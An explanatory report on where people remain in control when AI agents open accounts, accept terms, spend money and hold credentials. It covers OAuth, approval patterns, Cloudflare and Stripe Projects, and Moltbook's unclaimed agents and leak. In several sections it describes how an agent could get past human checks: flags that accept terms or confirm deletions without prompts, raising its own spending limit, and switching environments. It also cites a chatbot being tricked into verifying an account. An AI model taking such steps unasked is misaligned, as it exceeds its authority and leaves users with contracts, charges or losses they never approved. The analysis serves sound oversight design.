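# Human-in-the-loop design for agent platforms: where people are still needed when agents do the work

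## Agents, accounts and credentials: where a person can be placed

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person must decide on certain actions before they happen. The phrase is older than AI agents, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several traditions of its use. In aviation the person was there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. The user of an AI agent may now do all three at once, usually while trying to get something else done.

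An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools (commands, websites, programming interfaces) in a loop, choosing each step itself. An agent platform is a product or service on which agents run, or which agents use as customers. The responsible person is the human or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for its actions. Agents can run for a long time between human decisions. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Many services that agents use are still designed for a person to open the account, accept the terms or approve a risky step. Designers of agent platforms have to decide which of these tasks to keep for people.

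### What the agent does, and what it lacks

Suppose a potter asks an agent to build a small website that sells her bowls, and to put it online. The agent works in a repeating cycle, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. It reads the request and the state of its working folder, fetches any relevant stored notes, picks a next step, carries it out with a tool and reads the result, which it uses in the next round. It might write a product page in one round, then run the site in a later one, find that the checkout button does nothing, and go on to change the code. The software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, limits the number of steps, the cost and the time. It often also confines the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where mistakes do little damage.

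The agent can build the whole shop inside the sandbox without anyone's help, but to put it online, it has to act on computers that belong to other people. A hosting company rents out the server and a registrar sells the domain name. Each requires an account, so that it has a customer to bill and to hold to its rules, and the agent needs a means of payment. Because the agent calls these services through programming interfaces, with no person at a login page, each request has to carry a token, a string that shows the program may make the request. Tokens, passwords and keys are all credentials, meaning anything that proves to a service who is calling and what they may do.

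### Who is calling, and what they may do

A credential is used for both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. When the agent tries to publish the shop, the hosting company checks that the token belongs to the potter's account, and then checks whether the token permits publishing. A credential's scope is the set of resources and operations it permits. Tokens that pass the same authentication check can have different scopes. One might allow the agent only to publish to this site, while another might also allow it to delete the potter's databases or change her billing plan.

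If the potter gives an agent her own password, the hosting company's records will show her doing everything the agent did. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST was still seeking views from industry and government on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that access their systems and act with limited human supervision.

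There is an established way to avoid sharing the password. OAuth is the standard by which a user grants one program limited access to an account at another service; Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, set out the published version. A draft of its successor from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), illustrates the idea with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The potter is in nearly the same position, since her pictures of the bowls sit in an online album and the agent needs them for the shop. Packt's *Reference pages*, a developer's guide adapted from the 2012 standard, break the exchange into steps, which for her come to this:

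1. The agent platform sends her browser to the photo service, with a request that names the scope it wants, for example read access to one album.
2. The photo service asks her to log in and shows her a consent form.
3. If she agrees, the photo service sends her browser back to the platform with an authorisation code.
4. The platform exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the photo service returns only what the scope covers.

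The potter takes part in step 2 and in none of the later steps. Every later request relies on that one act of consent, so an over-broad scope is much worse than an over-broad answer to a single question. OAuth also has a route without a consent form. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the October 2026 draft of the successor to OAuth 2.0, describes both routes: a program can obtain access on behalf of a user through an approval interaction, or on its own behalf. A company that gives an agent its own credential takes the second route. Whoever set up the credential then made the human decision, perhaps months before the agent used it.

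### Seven points on the way to a finished shop

Consent to a scope is only one of the places where a person can stand. The shop passes through at least seven.

| Point | What a person decides | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and account opening | Whether the potter becomes this host's customer | The host may have an account with no responsible person behind it |
| Terms | Whether she accepts the contract and its prices | She and the host may later dispute whether she agreed to anything |
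| Credential issuance | What the agent's token permits, and for how long | The agent works with whatever scope the default gives it |
| Plan | Whether this host, this domain name and this budget make sense | An early wrong choice carries through the rest of the work |
| Single action | Whether to buy the domain or delete the test database now | The token's scope and the harness are the only limits left |
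| Finished result | Whether prices, postage and the returns policy are right | Customers find the mistakes |
| Later audit | Who authorised each action, and whether the agent kept within it | The same fault can recur without anyone knowing its cause |

A person who opens the account or issues the credential decides once, with little effort and little idea of what the agent will go on to do. A person who approves each action knows exactly what the agent proposes, but may be asked forty times in an afternoon. Approving the agent's plan seems like a good compromise, but the plan may not show what the agent will actually do. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. The potter might approve a plan with the line "set up hosting" and then find that the agent had signed a two-year contract.

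Checking only the finished result has the opposite problem, because the contract already exists by then. It also works better for some results than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking an outcome, among the properties that should determine how someone delegates a task. The potter can easily verify a price, but she probably can't verify that the checkout code keeps her customers' addresses private, even if the page looks tidy.

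### Approve, escalate, review

Zhou and colleagues find that production systems commonly arrange human oversight in three patterns. With approval before execution, the agent stops before each potentially consequential action and waits for approval. The user normally sees this as a permission prompt, a mid-task request to allow or refuse one proposed action. With escalation, the agent runs by itself under normal conditions and stops only when a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. With review after execution, the agent acts first and a person inspects the result before committing it or letting the work continue.

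An approval step can let a person change a proposed action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two tiers in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the first, the user confirms a proposed action. In the second, control returns to the user, who can change the details or add context before the action goes ahead. If the agent picks a misspelled domain name for the potter, the second tier is the useful one because the potter can correct the spelling. According to the same document, the agent must pause before a consequential action, present structured information to a decision-maker, and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision.

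Escalation takes more machinery, because something has to decide when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule:

$$\text{Escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent stops if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. Each condition depends on something that can be wrong. The first needs a sound estimate of success, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are mistaken. The second needs a list that somebody wrote in advance. The guide's examples of irreversible actions include purchases. If the list contains every purchase, the agent will stop for a three-dollar domain as well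 as a three-hundred-dollar one, and the spending limit will matter only for costs that build up without a purchase, such as metered computing.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses a different procedure to sort actions. Deny rules first block dangerous actions, allow rules then pass low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it does if it is wrong. For the shop, a deny rule might block deleting the live database, an allow rule might permit edits to page colours, and the decision to publish the site would go to the potter.

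A product that escalates an agent's questions may not send them to a person. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent is suspended until a higher authority answers, and that authority can be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow.

These patterns fit an older distinction between a human in the loop, who has to decide before a specified action can happen, and a human on the loop, who watches while the agent acts without waiting and can stop it or reverse what it did. Approval before execution puts a person in the loop. Escalation does so only for the actions it catches. For the others, a person is on the loop if someone is watching and has no part if nobody is. Review afterwards counts as on the loop only while there is something left to reverse. The potter can correct a wrong price on a page, but she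 can't call back an email that went to five hundred customers. Users appear to move from being in the loop to being on it as they gain experience. Anthropic's measurements of its deployed agents, as reported in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, suggest that experienced users approve automatically more often and also interrupt more often.

A person can also make the decisions beforehand and take no part in the run. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing agents before release, calls this role human-on-the-bridge. An expert prepares the tests, and the software then runs them without an expert reading every response. Someone who writes the deny rules for the potter's agent has much the same role.

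### Autonomy, auditability and speed

Deciding where to place a person involves a trade-off between autonomy, auditability and speed. Autonomy is the number of steps an agent takes without a person, auditability is whether someone can trace an action back to an authorisation, and speed is how soon the task is finished.

Auditability is the quantity people most easily misunderstand, because they equate it with having logs. Zhou and colleagues describe logs of every model call, tool call and decision branch, with traces that link each action to what led to it. Such a log can show that the agent bought a domain at 10:42. An audit trail must also show how the purchase was authorized. Either the potter approved this domain at this price at 10:41, or she issued a token on Monday that allowed domain purchases up to twenty dollars, and this agent used it. Auditability need not conflict with autonomy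 or speed here. Giving the agent its own narrow token, with a log that names it, reduces autonomy only a little and adds almost no time while the agent runs. A shared password is just as fast, but nobody can then tell the agent's purchases from the potter's.

Approvals are where the time goes. A simple model puts the total time for a task at

$$T = T_{\text{agent}} + n \cdot w$$

where $T_{\text{agent}}$ is the time the agent spends working, $n$ the number of approvals and $w$ the average wait for each. Take some invented figures for illustration. The agent needs 40 minutes of work for the shop, asks for 12 approvals, and waits 5 minutes on average for an answer. The shop takes 40 + 12 × 5 = 100 minutes. If the potter spends half a minute reading each request, she has given the job six minutes of attention and delayed it by an hour; for most of that hour the requests sat unread. With three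 approvals in place of twelve, the shop takes 55 minutes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search for and retrieve information, describes the same imbalance: a pause for a human costs almost nothing in computing and adds extreme delay.

This crude model assumes that the agent sits idle during each wait, but an agent could write product descriptions while a domain purchase is pending. Using an average also obscures the worst case, since a single request made at 11 p.m. and answered at 7 a.m. adds eight hours. In addition, $w$ depends on the supervisor's workload, because a person who supervises ten agents will answer each of them more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control" for this, and consider it crucial to know how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

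The formula's larger omission is mistakes. One approval that stops a misspelt domain name may save more time than all twelve take. The easiest way to reduce $w$ is to click without reading. At ten seconds an answer the shop takes 42 minutes, but approvals given that way are worth very little.

### People who watch machines that rarely fail

Engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In the condensed table reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time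 to veto and then goes ahead. The boundary between in the loop and on the loop runs between these two levels, because an absent operator stops the machine at level 5 but not at level 6. Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers stretched the scale too far. The original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", but running a shop takes hundreds of steps, so the potter's agent can be at level 5 for purchases and level 8 for page colours at the same time. They also doubt that a low level always means the machine has little power. For example, an agent that offers the potter three hosting companies has already made most of the choice if she knows of no others.

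*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, makes the case against relying on a human monitor. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are badly suited to both. Vigilance studies had found that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual watch for only about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a sense of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely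 need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, as an escalation rule in effect does for an agent, and then asked who notices when the alarm itself is broken. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the whole pattern now applies to AI agents and that long use of agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs, though they call the evidence about agents emerging. The half-hour figure does not carry over directly, because Bainbridge's operators watched dials on which nothing happened, while a permission prompt at least requires the user to act. But Bainbridge also considered requiring operators to act. The classic way to keep them attentive was to make them fill in a log, which failed because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Users can press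 an approve button in the same way. This is called approval fatigue, the decline in attention that occurs when a system keeps asking people to approve mostly harmless actions.

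## An agent opens a hosting account: Cloudflare and Stripe Projects

The potter's agent can't put her shop online until she has an account with a hosting company. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, announced a protocol it had designed with the payments company Stripe. It lets an agent open a Cloudflare account for its user, start a paid subscription, buy a domain, receive a token and publish a site. The agent works through Stripe Projects, an add-on for Stripe's command-line tool, so it issues short text commands instead of navigating web pages. After a preview the month before, Stripe opened the tool to everyone that spring with 32 providers whose services an agent can set up this way.

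### Catalogue, identity, payment

Cloudflare divides the protocol into discovery, authorisation and payment.

The agent discovers services by running `stripe projects catalog`, which returns a machine-readable list. It then picks what the job needs, which for the shop means hosting and a domain. Render, another hosting company in the network, defines an account as the customer's relationship with one provider, a service as something the provider offers at a price, and a resource as the particular instance a customer gets, such as the potter's database, along with its credentials.

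Cloudflare says users don't need to know the available services beforehand or give any input, so the potter may end up with a host she has never heard of. The catalogue contains only companies that have joined, which makes the agent's choice narrower than it looks. In its documentation, Stripe instructs agents to check the catalogue first and not to tell users to sign up by hand for the services in it.

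Authorisation relies on the potter having already signed in to Stripe. When her agent asks for a Cloudflare service, the exchange goes like this:

1. Stripe attests to her identity, which means it vouches to Cloudflare that the request comes from a signed-in user with a particular email address.
2. If Cloudflare has no account under that address, it creates one.
3. If she already has an account, Cloudflare sends her through OAuth, and she has to consent before the agent can use it.
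4. Cloudflare returns a credential to the Stripe tool, which stores it and makes it available to the agent.

Only existing customers get a consent form. This makes sense for protecting property, since an existing account may hold live sites that an agent could break, while a new one is empty. But opening an account also starts a new business relationship, and the potter is less involved in that than in connecting an existing account.

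Stripe's attestation provides authentication, although Cloudflare calls this part authorisation. Cloudflare learns whose agent is calling, but has to infer whether the potter wanted a Cloudflare account from her signing in to Stripe and setting an agent to work.

Stripe gives the provider a payment token that stands in for her card. The provider charges the token, and the agent never sees the card number. Cloudflare says Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider by default. In a July 2026 roadmap, Stripe planned a public preview of these tokens for European countries in the last quarter of the year.

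### What the person still does

An ordinary signup asks the potter to do nearly everything herself. The protocol removes most of those steps and moves the rest to Stripe.

| Step | Ordinary signup | Through Stripe Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a host | She compares companies | The agent picks from the catalogue |
| Proving who she is | She fills in a form and confirms her email address | She signs in to Stripe, which vouches for her |
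| Accepting terms | She ticks a box | Cloudflare still requires her acceptance |
| Paying | She enters her card details at each company | She adds a payment method to Stripe once |
| Using an account she already has | She logs in | She consents through OAuth |
| Getting a token | She creates one on the host's website and copies it | The Stripe tool fetches it for the agent |
| Buying the domain and publishing | She does both | The agent does both |

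*Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, a report by the software news site InfoQ, also lists four human actions, but its list is slightly different. It includes the Stripe sign-in, the terms, the billing setup and "merge decisions", meaning the choice to accept new code into a project's main version. Merge decisions depend on how a team handles its code. The protocol doesn't require them, though it does require consent for an existing account.

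The potter can take most of these steps before the agent starts. To avoid browser pop-ups, Stripe's documentation recommends signing in, linking the provider accounts and adding a payment method before beginning the agent session. If each step would delay the agent by the five minutes assumed in the earlier example, doing all three in advance saves 15 minutes. But she has to make these decisions before she knows what the agent will buy.

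Some of the remaining steps depend on a person more firmly than others. Signing in opens a browser, and Stripe instructs agents to stop until the user confirms that she has finished. The payment method is a stronger barrier. HeyGen, a video-generation company in the catalogue, warns that nobody can set up billing in the non-interactive mode meant for agents. An agent that tries to buy without a payment method on file gets an error and a link to a Stripe checkout page. OAuth consent also depends on the user's login at the provider. The terms of service are much easier for an agent to get past.

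### The companies' case for fewer steps

The providers say they removed these steps because a coding agent can now write an application but then gets stuck setting up the services it needs. On Stripe's product page, Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the hosting company Vercel, argues that agents need predictable steps and real credentials because "they can't navigate dashboards or guess at configuration." Matt Cunningham of Fly.io, another host, welcomes a setup "without needing a human in the loop to get credentials." Michael Grinich, who runs the login company WorkOS, is more concerned that human developers lose momentum whenever they leave their work to set up a service.

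Cloudflare makes the same argument to companies that build coding agents. Their users want to publish what they have made, and confusing authorisation screens get in the way. Yip, in *E2B sandboxes are now available through Stripe Projects*, adds a practical complaint from E2B, which rents out sandboxes. Previously, a developer would generate a key, name it something like "agent-testing-foo-1234", and hope to remember which agent used it when something broke. This complaint concerns auditability as well as speed, since a standard procedure that ties each resource to a project could leave a better record than a hurried human does.

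Stripe also has evidence of demand. *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (Banna, June 2026) reported that agents made 70% of the requests for API resources that came through Stripe's command-line tool and accounted for nearly 40% of the traffic to its documentation. These figures don't measure how much time the removed steps used to take or how often a person at one of those steps caught a mistake, and the companies' endorsements don't give figures for either. All of these companies also gain customers when signing up gets easier.

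InfoQ found that the other major cloud providers, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, still required a person to create the account and handle the credentials.

### Can an agent accept a contract?

Cloudflare's announcement says that humans "must accept Cloudflare's terms of service", but Stripe's documentation lists an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt. Anyone who can run the command, including the agent, can add the option. Stripe's command reference uses it in an example that adds a paid analytics plan with all prompts switched off. HeyGen's instructions for agents also include it, along with a second option that confirms the paid service.

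Stripe has also published instructions that tell agents to use the `--accept-tos` option. In one earlier copy, *stripe-projects*, an agent that gets an error about unaccepted developer or provider terms has to run the command again with the option. Tessl, a directory of agent instructions, has a copy, also called *stripe-projects*, that it lists as matching Stripe's code repository on 7 October 2026. That copy includes the option in the command that sets up a project. A September copy on Stripe's product website leaves the option out.

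So the contract requires a person to accept the terms, but the software doesn't enforce this. The command is the same whether the agent adds the option because the potter has read Cloudflare's terms and told it to accept them, or adds it to get rid of an error message when nobody has decided to accept them.

US law doesn't require a person to read a contract's terms for the contract to be formed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. According to the act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from how the machine is programmed and used. The drafters were thinking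 of programs that stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce autonomous ones and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

This makes it hard for the potter to escape a contract just because software clicked the button. The outcome is less clear if she told the agent to buy one month of hosting and it signed up for two years. Section 14 allows a contract to form without human review, but that doesn't mean every act of a program binds the person who runs it, whatever her instructions. For a human employee, a court would ask what authority the employee had or appeared to have. The same question arises when an AI agent misreads its instructions, and Section 14 doesn't resolve it.

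Stripe (2026) tries to close this gap in its developer terms of 18 March. The user acknowledges that her agent is an electronic agent under UETA and similar laws, and that its transactions bind her. She is responsible for them as if she had acted herself, even if she didn't authorise or review them, the agent exceeded its authority, or a bug or hallucination caused the purchase. The exception is a technical error on Stripe's side. Each time she adds a service, she also accepts its provider's terms "as presented to you during the provisioning process."

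Those last words are awkward for a purchase with the prompts switched off, where the provider may have shown its terms only to the agent. Cloudflare doesn't explain why it insists on a person, but there is an obvious legal reason. If the potter accepts the terms herself, Cloudflare never has to argue about what her agent was allowed to agree to. Accepting takes her a few seconds and she may not read the terms, so it does little to check the agent's judgement, but it provides evidence of who the customer is and that she agreed.

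Stripe's terms are clearer about the potter's responsibility than about anyone else's. Her hosting contract is with the provider, which also charges her and handles disputes. She has to report any unauthorised transaction to the provider, and Stripe has no obligation to resolve it. The terms don't specify what the company that made the agent owes her if its model caused the mistake, so she would have to check the agent's own terms. She also declares that she is acting as a business or professional, not as a consumer. She can truthfully declare this because she sells bowls, but a neighbour who wants a site for a family reunion can't use Stripe Projects under these terms.

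### A limit for each provider

Cloudflare presents the default spending limit as its answer to a user who worries that an agent will buy dozens of domains and leave her with a massive bill. It works as an answer for one company. If $L_i$ is the monthly limit for provider $i$, the most that $n$ providers can charge together is

$$S_{\max} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i$$

With five providers limited to 100 dollars each, the potter's agent can spend 500 dollars a month without exceeding any limit. Stripe's documentation now warns about this with an example in which three providers and a "global" limit of 100 dollars allow 300 dollars of spending. The word "global" is misleading because the limit is only a default that applies to each provider separately.

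The total also grows as the agent adds providers. Stripe listed 32 providers in the spring, 49 in June and more than 60 by late 2026. With a limit of 100 dollars each, 60 providers would allow 6,000 dollars a month in spending. The potter's shop will need far fewer, and many of the services have free plans. But by default the agent decides how many providers to use, and Stripe instructs it to suggest three to five complementary services after each one it successfully adds.

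The default monthly limit on the payment token is also uncertain. Kernel, which runs web browsers for agents, says it is often 50 dollars, half of Cloudflare's figure, and warns that payment for its own 200-dollar plan will fail unless the user raises the limit first. The potter would do well to check the limit on her own account.

Since the launch, Stripe has added a combined view of spending across providers and custom limits for each one, which Banna announced in June. The potter can therefore allow more for hosting than for an AI model. In late 2026, there was still no single limit on total spending in Stripe's documentation. Stripe advised users to set provider limits that add up to their budget.

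For a budget of 100 dollars and five providers, that could mean 20 dollars each. This is clumsy, because a 25-dollar hosting plan would fail even if the other four providers had charged nothing. And if the agent adds a sixth provider, the global limit applies to it, so a global limit of 100 dollars would double the possible total to 200. The potter therefore has to lower the global limit as well, which she is unlikely to think of if she believes it already covers everything.

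According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer of its developer platform can set a hard monthly limit on total spending for an organisation or a single project, though enforcement lags and spending can slightly exceed the limit. This is easier for OpenAI because it only has to count its own charges. But Stripe already adds up spending across providers to display it, so it seems to have most of what it would need for a limit that covers them all.

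An agent that hits the limit could also try to raise it, much as it might retry any other failed command, because the command that raises the limit belongs to the same tool the agent uses. Stripe's documentation describes a way to run this command without prompts and mentions no extra check that a person is present. The instructions on Stripe's product website list every command beginning with `stripe` among the tools an agent may use. The potter can prevent this by adding a rule to the agent's harness that denies changes to billing, but she has to know that she needs one.

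### Purchases and accounts that nobody notices

Spending limits don't help when the agent buys the wrong thing cheaply. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the prompt specified the domain superseal.club but the agent bought superseal.cc. The budget and the identity check could both work and the user would still own the wrong domain. A single permission prompt showing the domain and its price would give her a good chance to catch the error. Cloudflare says the agent asks for approval "when necessary", but its example is a missing payment method.

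Patrick Hughes, a developer whom InfoQ also quotes, points out that purchases such as domains and subscriptions "do not unwind." He describes an agent that keeps retrying a faulty request overnight and turns a five-dollar task into a 400-dollar bill. In that case, the default limit should stop charges from one provider at 100 dollars, which is still twenty times the expected cost. Hughes recommends a hard budget for each run, audit logs, a fast way to stop the agent and an idempotency key on every purchase. The key is an identifier that lets the seller recognise a repeated request and charge for it only once.

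Losses that build up slowly are harder to notice. Plans at Daytona, which rents out computing environments, renew automatically. If the agent takes out a 20-dollar monthly plan for a test and the potter forgets about it, she will pay 240 dollars over a year without coming near a monthly limit. Stripe's spending command would show her this charge, but only if she runs it, and it leaves out some others. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for apps, charges nothing at first and later sends invoices through its own website, according to its *Stripe Projects quickstart*. The customer has to add a payment method there herself, so a person is involved again at that point, but the combined total in Stripe will be too low because it omits those invoices.

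### Depending on one login

Each provider relies on Stripe to verify who the user is, so the potter's Stripe login becomes much more important. Someone who takes it over may be able to open accounts in her name with dozens of companies and charge them to her card. With ordinary signups, the thief would have to pass each company's checks. But she has one login to protect instead of dozens of passwords, and Stripe, which handles payments, has strong reasons to protect it.

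Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol, and calls such a platform an orchestrator. Banna announced a similar change, which lets other platforms create limited credentials and set up services for their own users. A provider then relies on the identity checks of whichever orchestrator sends the request. A normal signup verifies an email address by having the user click a link, but sysdesign-wiki, an anonymous engineering wiki and a weak source, points out that here the provider has to trust that the orchestrator verified the address earlier. The wiki also describes as unsettled what should happen if two orchestrators vouch for the same address, or if the customer disputes a charge on an account her agent has just created.

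In one objection that InfoQ collected, a commenter wrote sarcastically that having to register domains by hand had been the main thing holding back his attempts to defraud the elderly. Stripe Projects does at least begin with a signed-in user, whereas some services let an agent register before any person has identified themselves. Investigators can therefore start with the Stripe account, provided it isn't stolen or false. But signing in doesn't make registering hundreds of domains tedious, as doing it by hand does.

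Another commenter described problems with accounts that Fly.io used to create for its users at Sentry, an error-monitoring service. The commenter said users could reach these accounts only through Fly.io and couldn't transfer them. Stripe Projects appears to avoid the worst of this. RevenueCat accounts created through Stripe have no password at first, but users can set one with the same email address and then log in directly. Stripe's terms allow it to suspend anyone's access to Projects at any time and for any reason, so the potter should set passwords at her providers while she still has access.

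### Where the keys go

Once the agent has set up a service, the Stripe tool fetches the provider's credentials and stores them in Stripe's online Secret Store. It also puts an encrypted copy in the project folder on the potter's computer and writes an unencrypted copy to a file called `.env`, where the software she is developing can read it. The tool restricts this file so that only her user account can open it, and sets version control, the system that records and shares changes to code, to ignore it.

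These measures protect the keys from other people but do little to keep them from the agent, which normally runs under the potter's user account and needs the keys for its work. Stripe's instructions tell agents never to display credential values, but they don't technically prevent an agent from doing so. The potter also has no say in what a new token permits during any of the four human steps, so she depends on the scope the provider chose.

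If a key leaks, the potter or the agent can replace it with `stripe projects rotate`. E2B and Daytona both say that this issues a new key and revokes the old one. Stripe advises users on its support page to rotate immediately if they accidentally share a credentials file, and then to remove the file from the project's history. Stripe Projects updates only the local file, however, and leaves it to the user to put credentials on the production host. If the potter rotates a leaked key without updating the host, her shop could stop working because it still uses the old key.

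In June, Stripe added named environments, which keep separate credentials for development and production. Banna says agents use the development environment by default, so they can't affect production even if they go "off-script". This should prevent many accidents, but the agent's tool also includes the command that switches environments. The separation protects production only if the agent can't run that command or read the production keys.

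Removing a service is more drastic than replacing its key, because the provider deletes the resource and Stripe warns that this can't be undone. HeyGen also revokes the key at the same time. The tool normally asks for confirmation, but the `--auto-confirm` option answers yes automatically, so an agent can delete the potter's database without a human decision, even though it can't add a card to her account. After the removal, old credentials stay in her local files until she deletes them or refreshes the files, and Stripe's link to the provider account remains authorised until she explicitly ends it.

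## Accounts that agents open first and people claim later: Moltbook and self-signup services

With Stripe Projects, the potter signs in before her agent opens any account. Some services let the agent register by itself first. It receives a credential and gives her a claim link, a web address where she can take ownership of the account. She may open the link the next morning or never, and until she does, no one is responsible for the account.

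On Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, agents opened accounts first and people claimed them later. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched the forum in late January 2026 as a place where agents would post, comment and vote while humans watched.

### How an agent joined Moltbook

Moltbook's front page at launch, which the computer scientist Simon Willison recorded on his blog, listed three steps. The user told their agent to read an instruction file, the agent signed up and sent back a claim link, and the user posted on X to verify that the agent was theirs.

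A copy of the file at Playbooks, a directory of agent instructions, shows that the agent only had to send one request with a name and a description of itself. The reply contained the claim link, a short verification code and a key that the agent needed for every later request. Once its human had posted, the agent would be "activated", according to the file. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents and their owners, gives the typical wording of these posts as "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook".

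The post was a weak form of identification, but unlike a private email check, it let anyone see which X account had vouched for which agent. Moltbook's original terms allowed each X account to claim one agent. They made agents responsible for the content they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. The rule about agents could not be enforced, because an agent owns nothing that a court could take and can open a new account if it loses the old one, so only a person who had claimed an agent could really be held responsible for it.

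### 1.5 million agents, 16,000 claims

Within days, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. Two security investigations found far fewer people. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, counted about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. Jameson O'Reilly, a hacker interviewed for Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, counted a little over 16,000 verified accounts and about 1.47 million unverified ones.

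The two counts of people roughly agree, and a gap of about a thousand isn't surprising because Wiz counted owners while O'Reilly counted accounts that had completed verification. Wiz divided 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners, got 88 agents per person, and concluded that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots." But if owners had verified only 16,000 accounts, the average owner had claimed about one agent, as the terms required, and nobody had taken responsibility for the other 1.47 million. Wiz's calculation depends on the known owners having created those accounts, and neither count shows that they did.

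Anyone could have created them. Wiz found that without a rate limit, which caps how many requests one caller can make in a given time, a simple loop could register millions of agents. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, a Bengali article based on BBC reporting, mentions one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 of the accounts came from a single address. That would be a third of the total, though the estimate is third-hand.

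Most of the accounts were probably empty. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found that only 20,894 agents, about 1.4% of those registered, had posted by 2 February. It attributes the silent accounts to Moltbook automatically creating agents for owners who never set them up. Automated registration seems a better explanation, because the instruction file has the agent register itself and there were few owners.

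So about 99 in 100 registered agents had no recorded owner. For the rest, having an owner meant that whoever controlled an X account had posted a sentence. O'Reilly showed that this didn't have to be a person by tricking Grok, xAI's chatbot, into creating and verifying a Moltbook account. Wiz found that humans could send posts through the same interface as agents, so an "agent" didn't have to be an AI model. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents active up to the end of March, could not determine which of them acted autonomously and which were directed or operated by a human.

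Even a genuine claim becomes less useful for reaching an agent's owner over time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined 181,946 Moltbook agents and found an owner's X handle for 97% of them, probably because its data came mostly from agents that had taken part in discussions. When the researchers tried to contact the owners of a smaller group, 213 of the 1,494 handles belonged to accounts that had been suspended, renamed or deleted. They found usable email addresses for 58 agents and no way to contact the owners of 256. Anyone harmed by one of those 256 agents would have had the same difficulty reaching its owner.

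### The leak and the restart

On 31 January, Wiz told Schlicht that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. The database held 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts. Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

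An attacker with an agent's key could post as that agent. The database also held the claim links' secret tokens and the verification codes. O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker could therefore have claimed any of the 1.47 million unverified accounts before its legitimate owner did. Unlike an ordinary account, an unclaimed one has no owner on record who might notice the theft, so the thief can become its first recorded owner.

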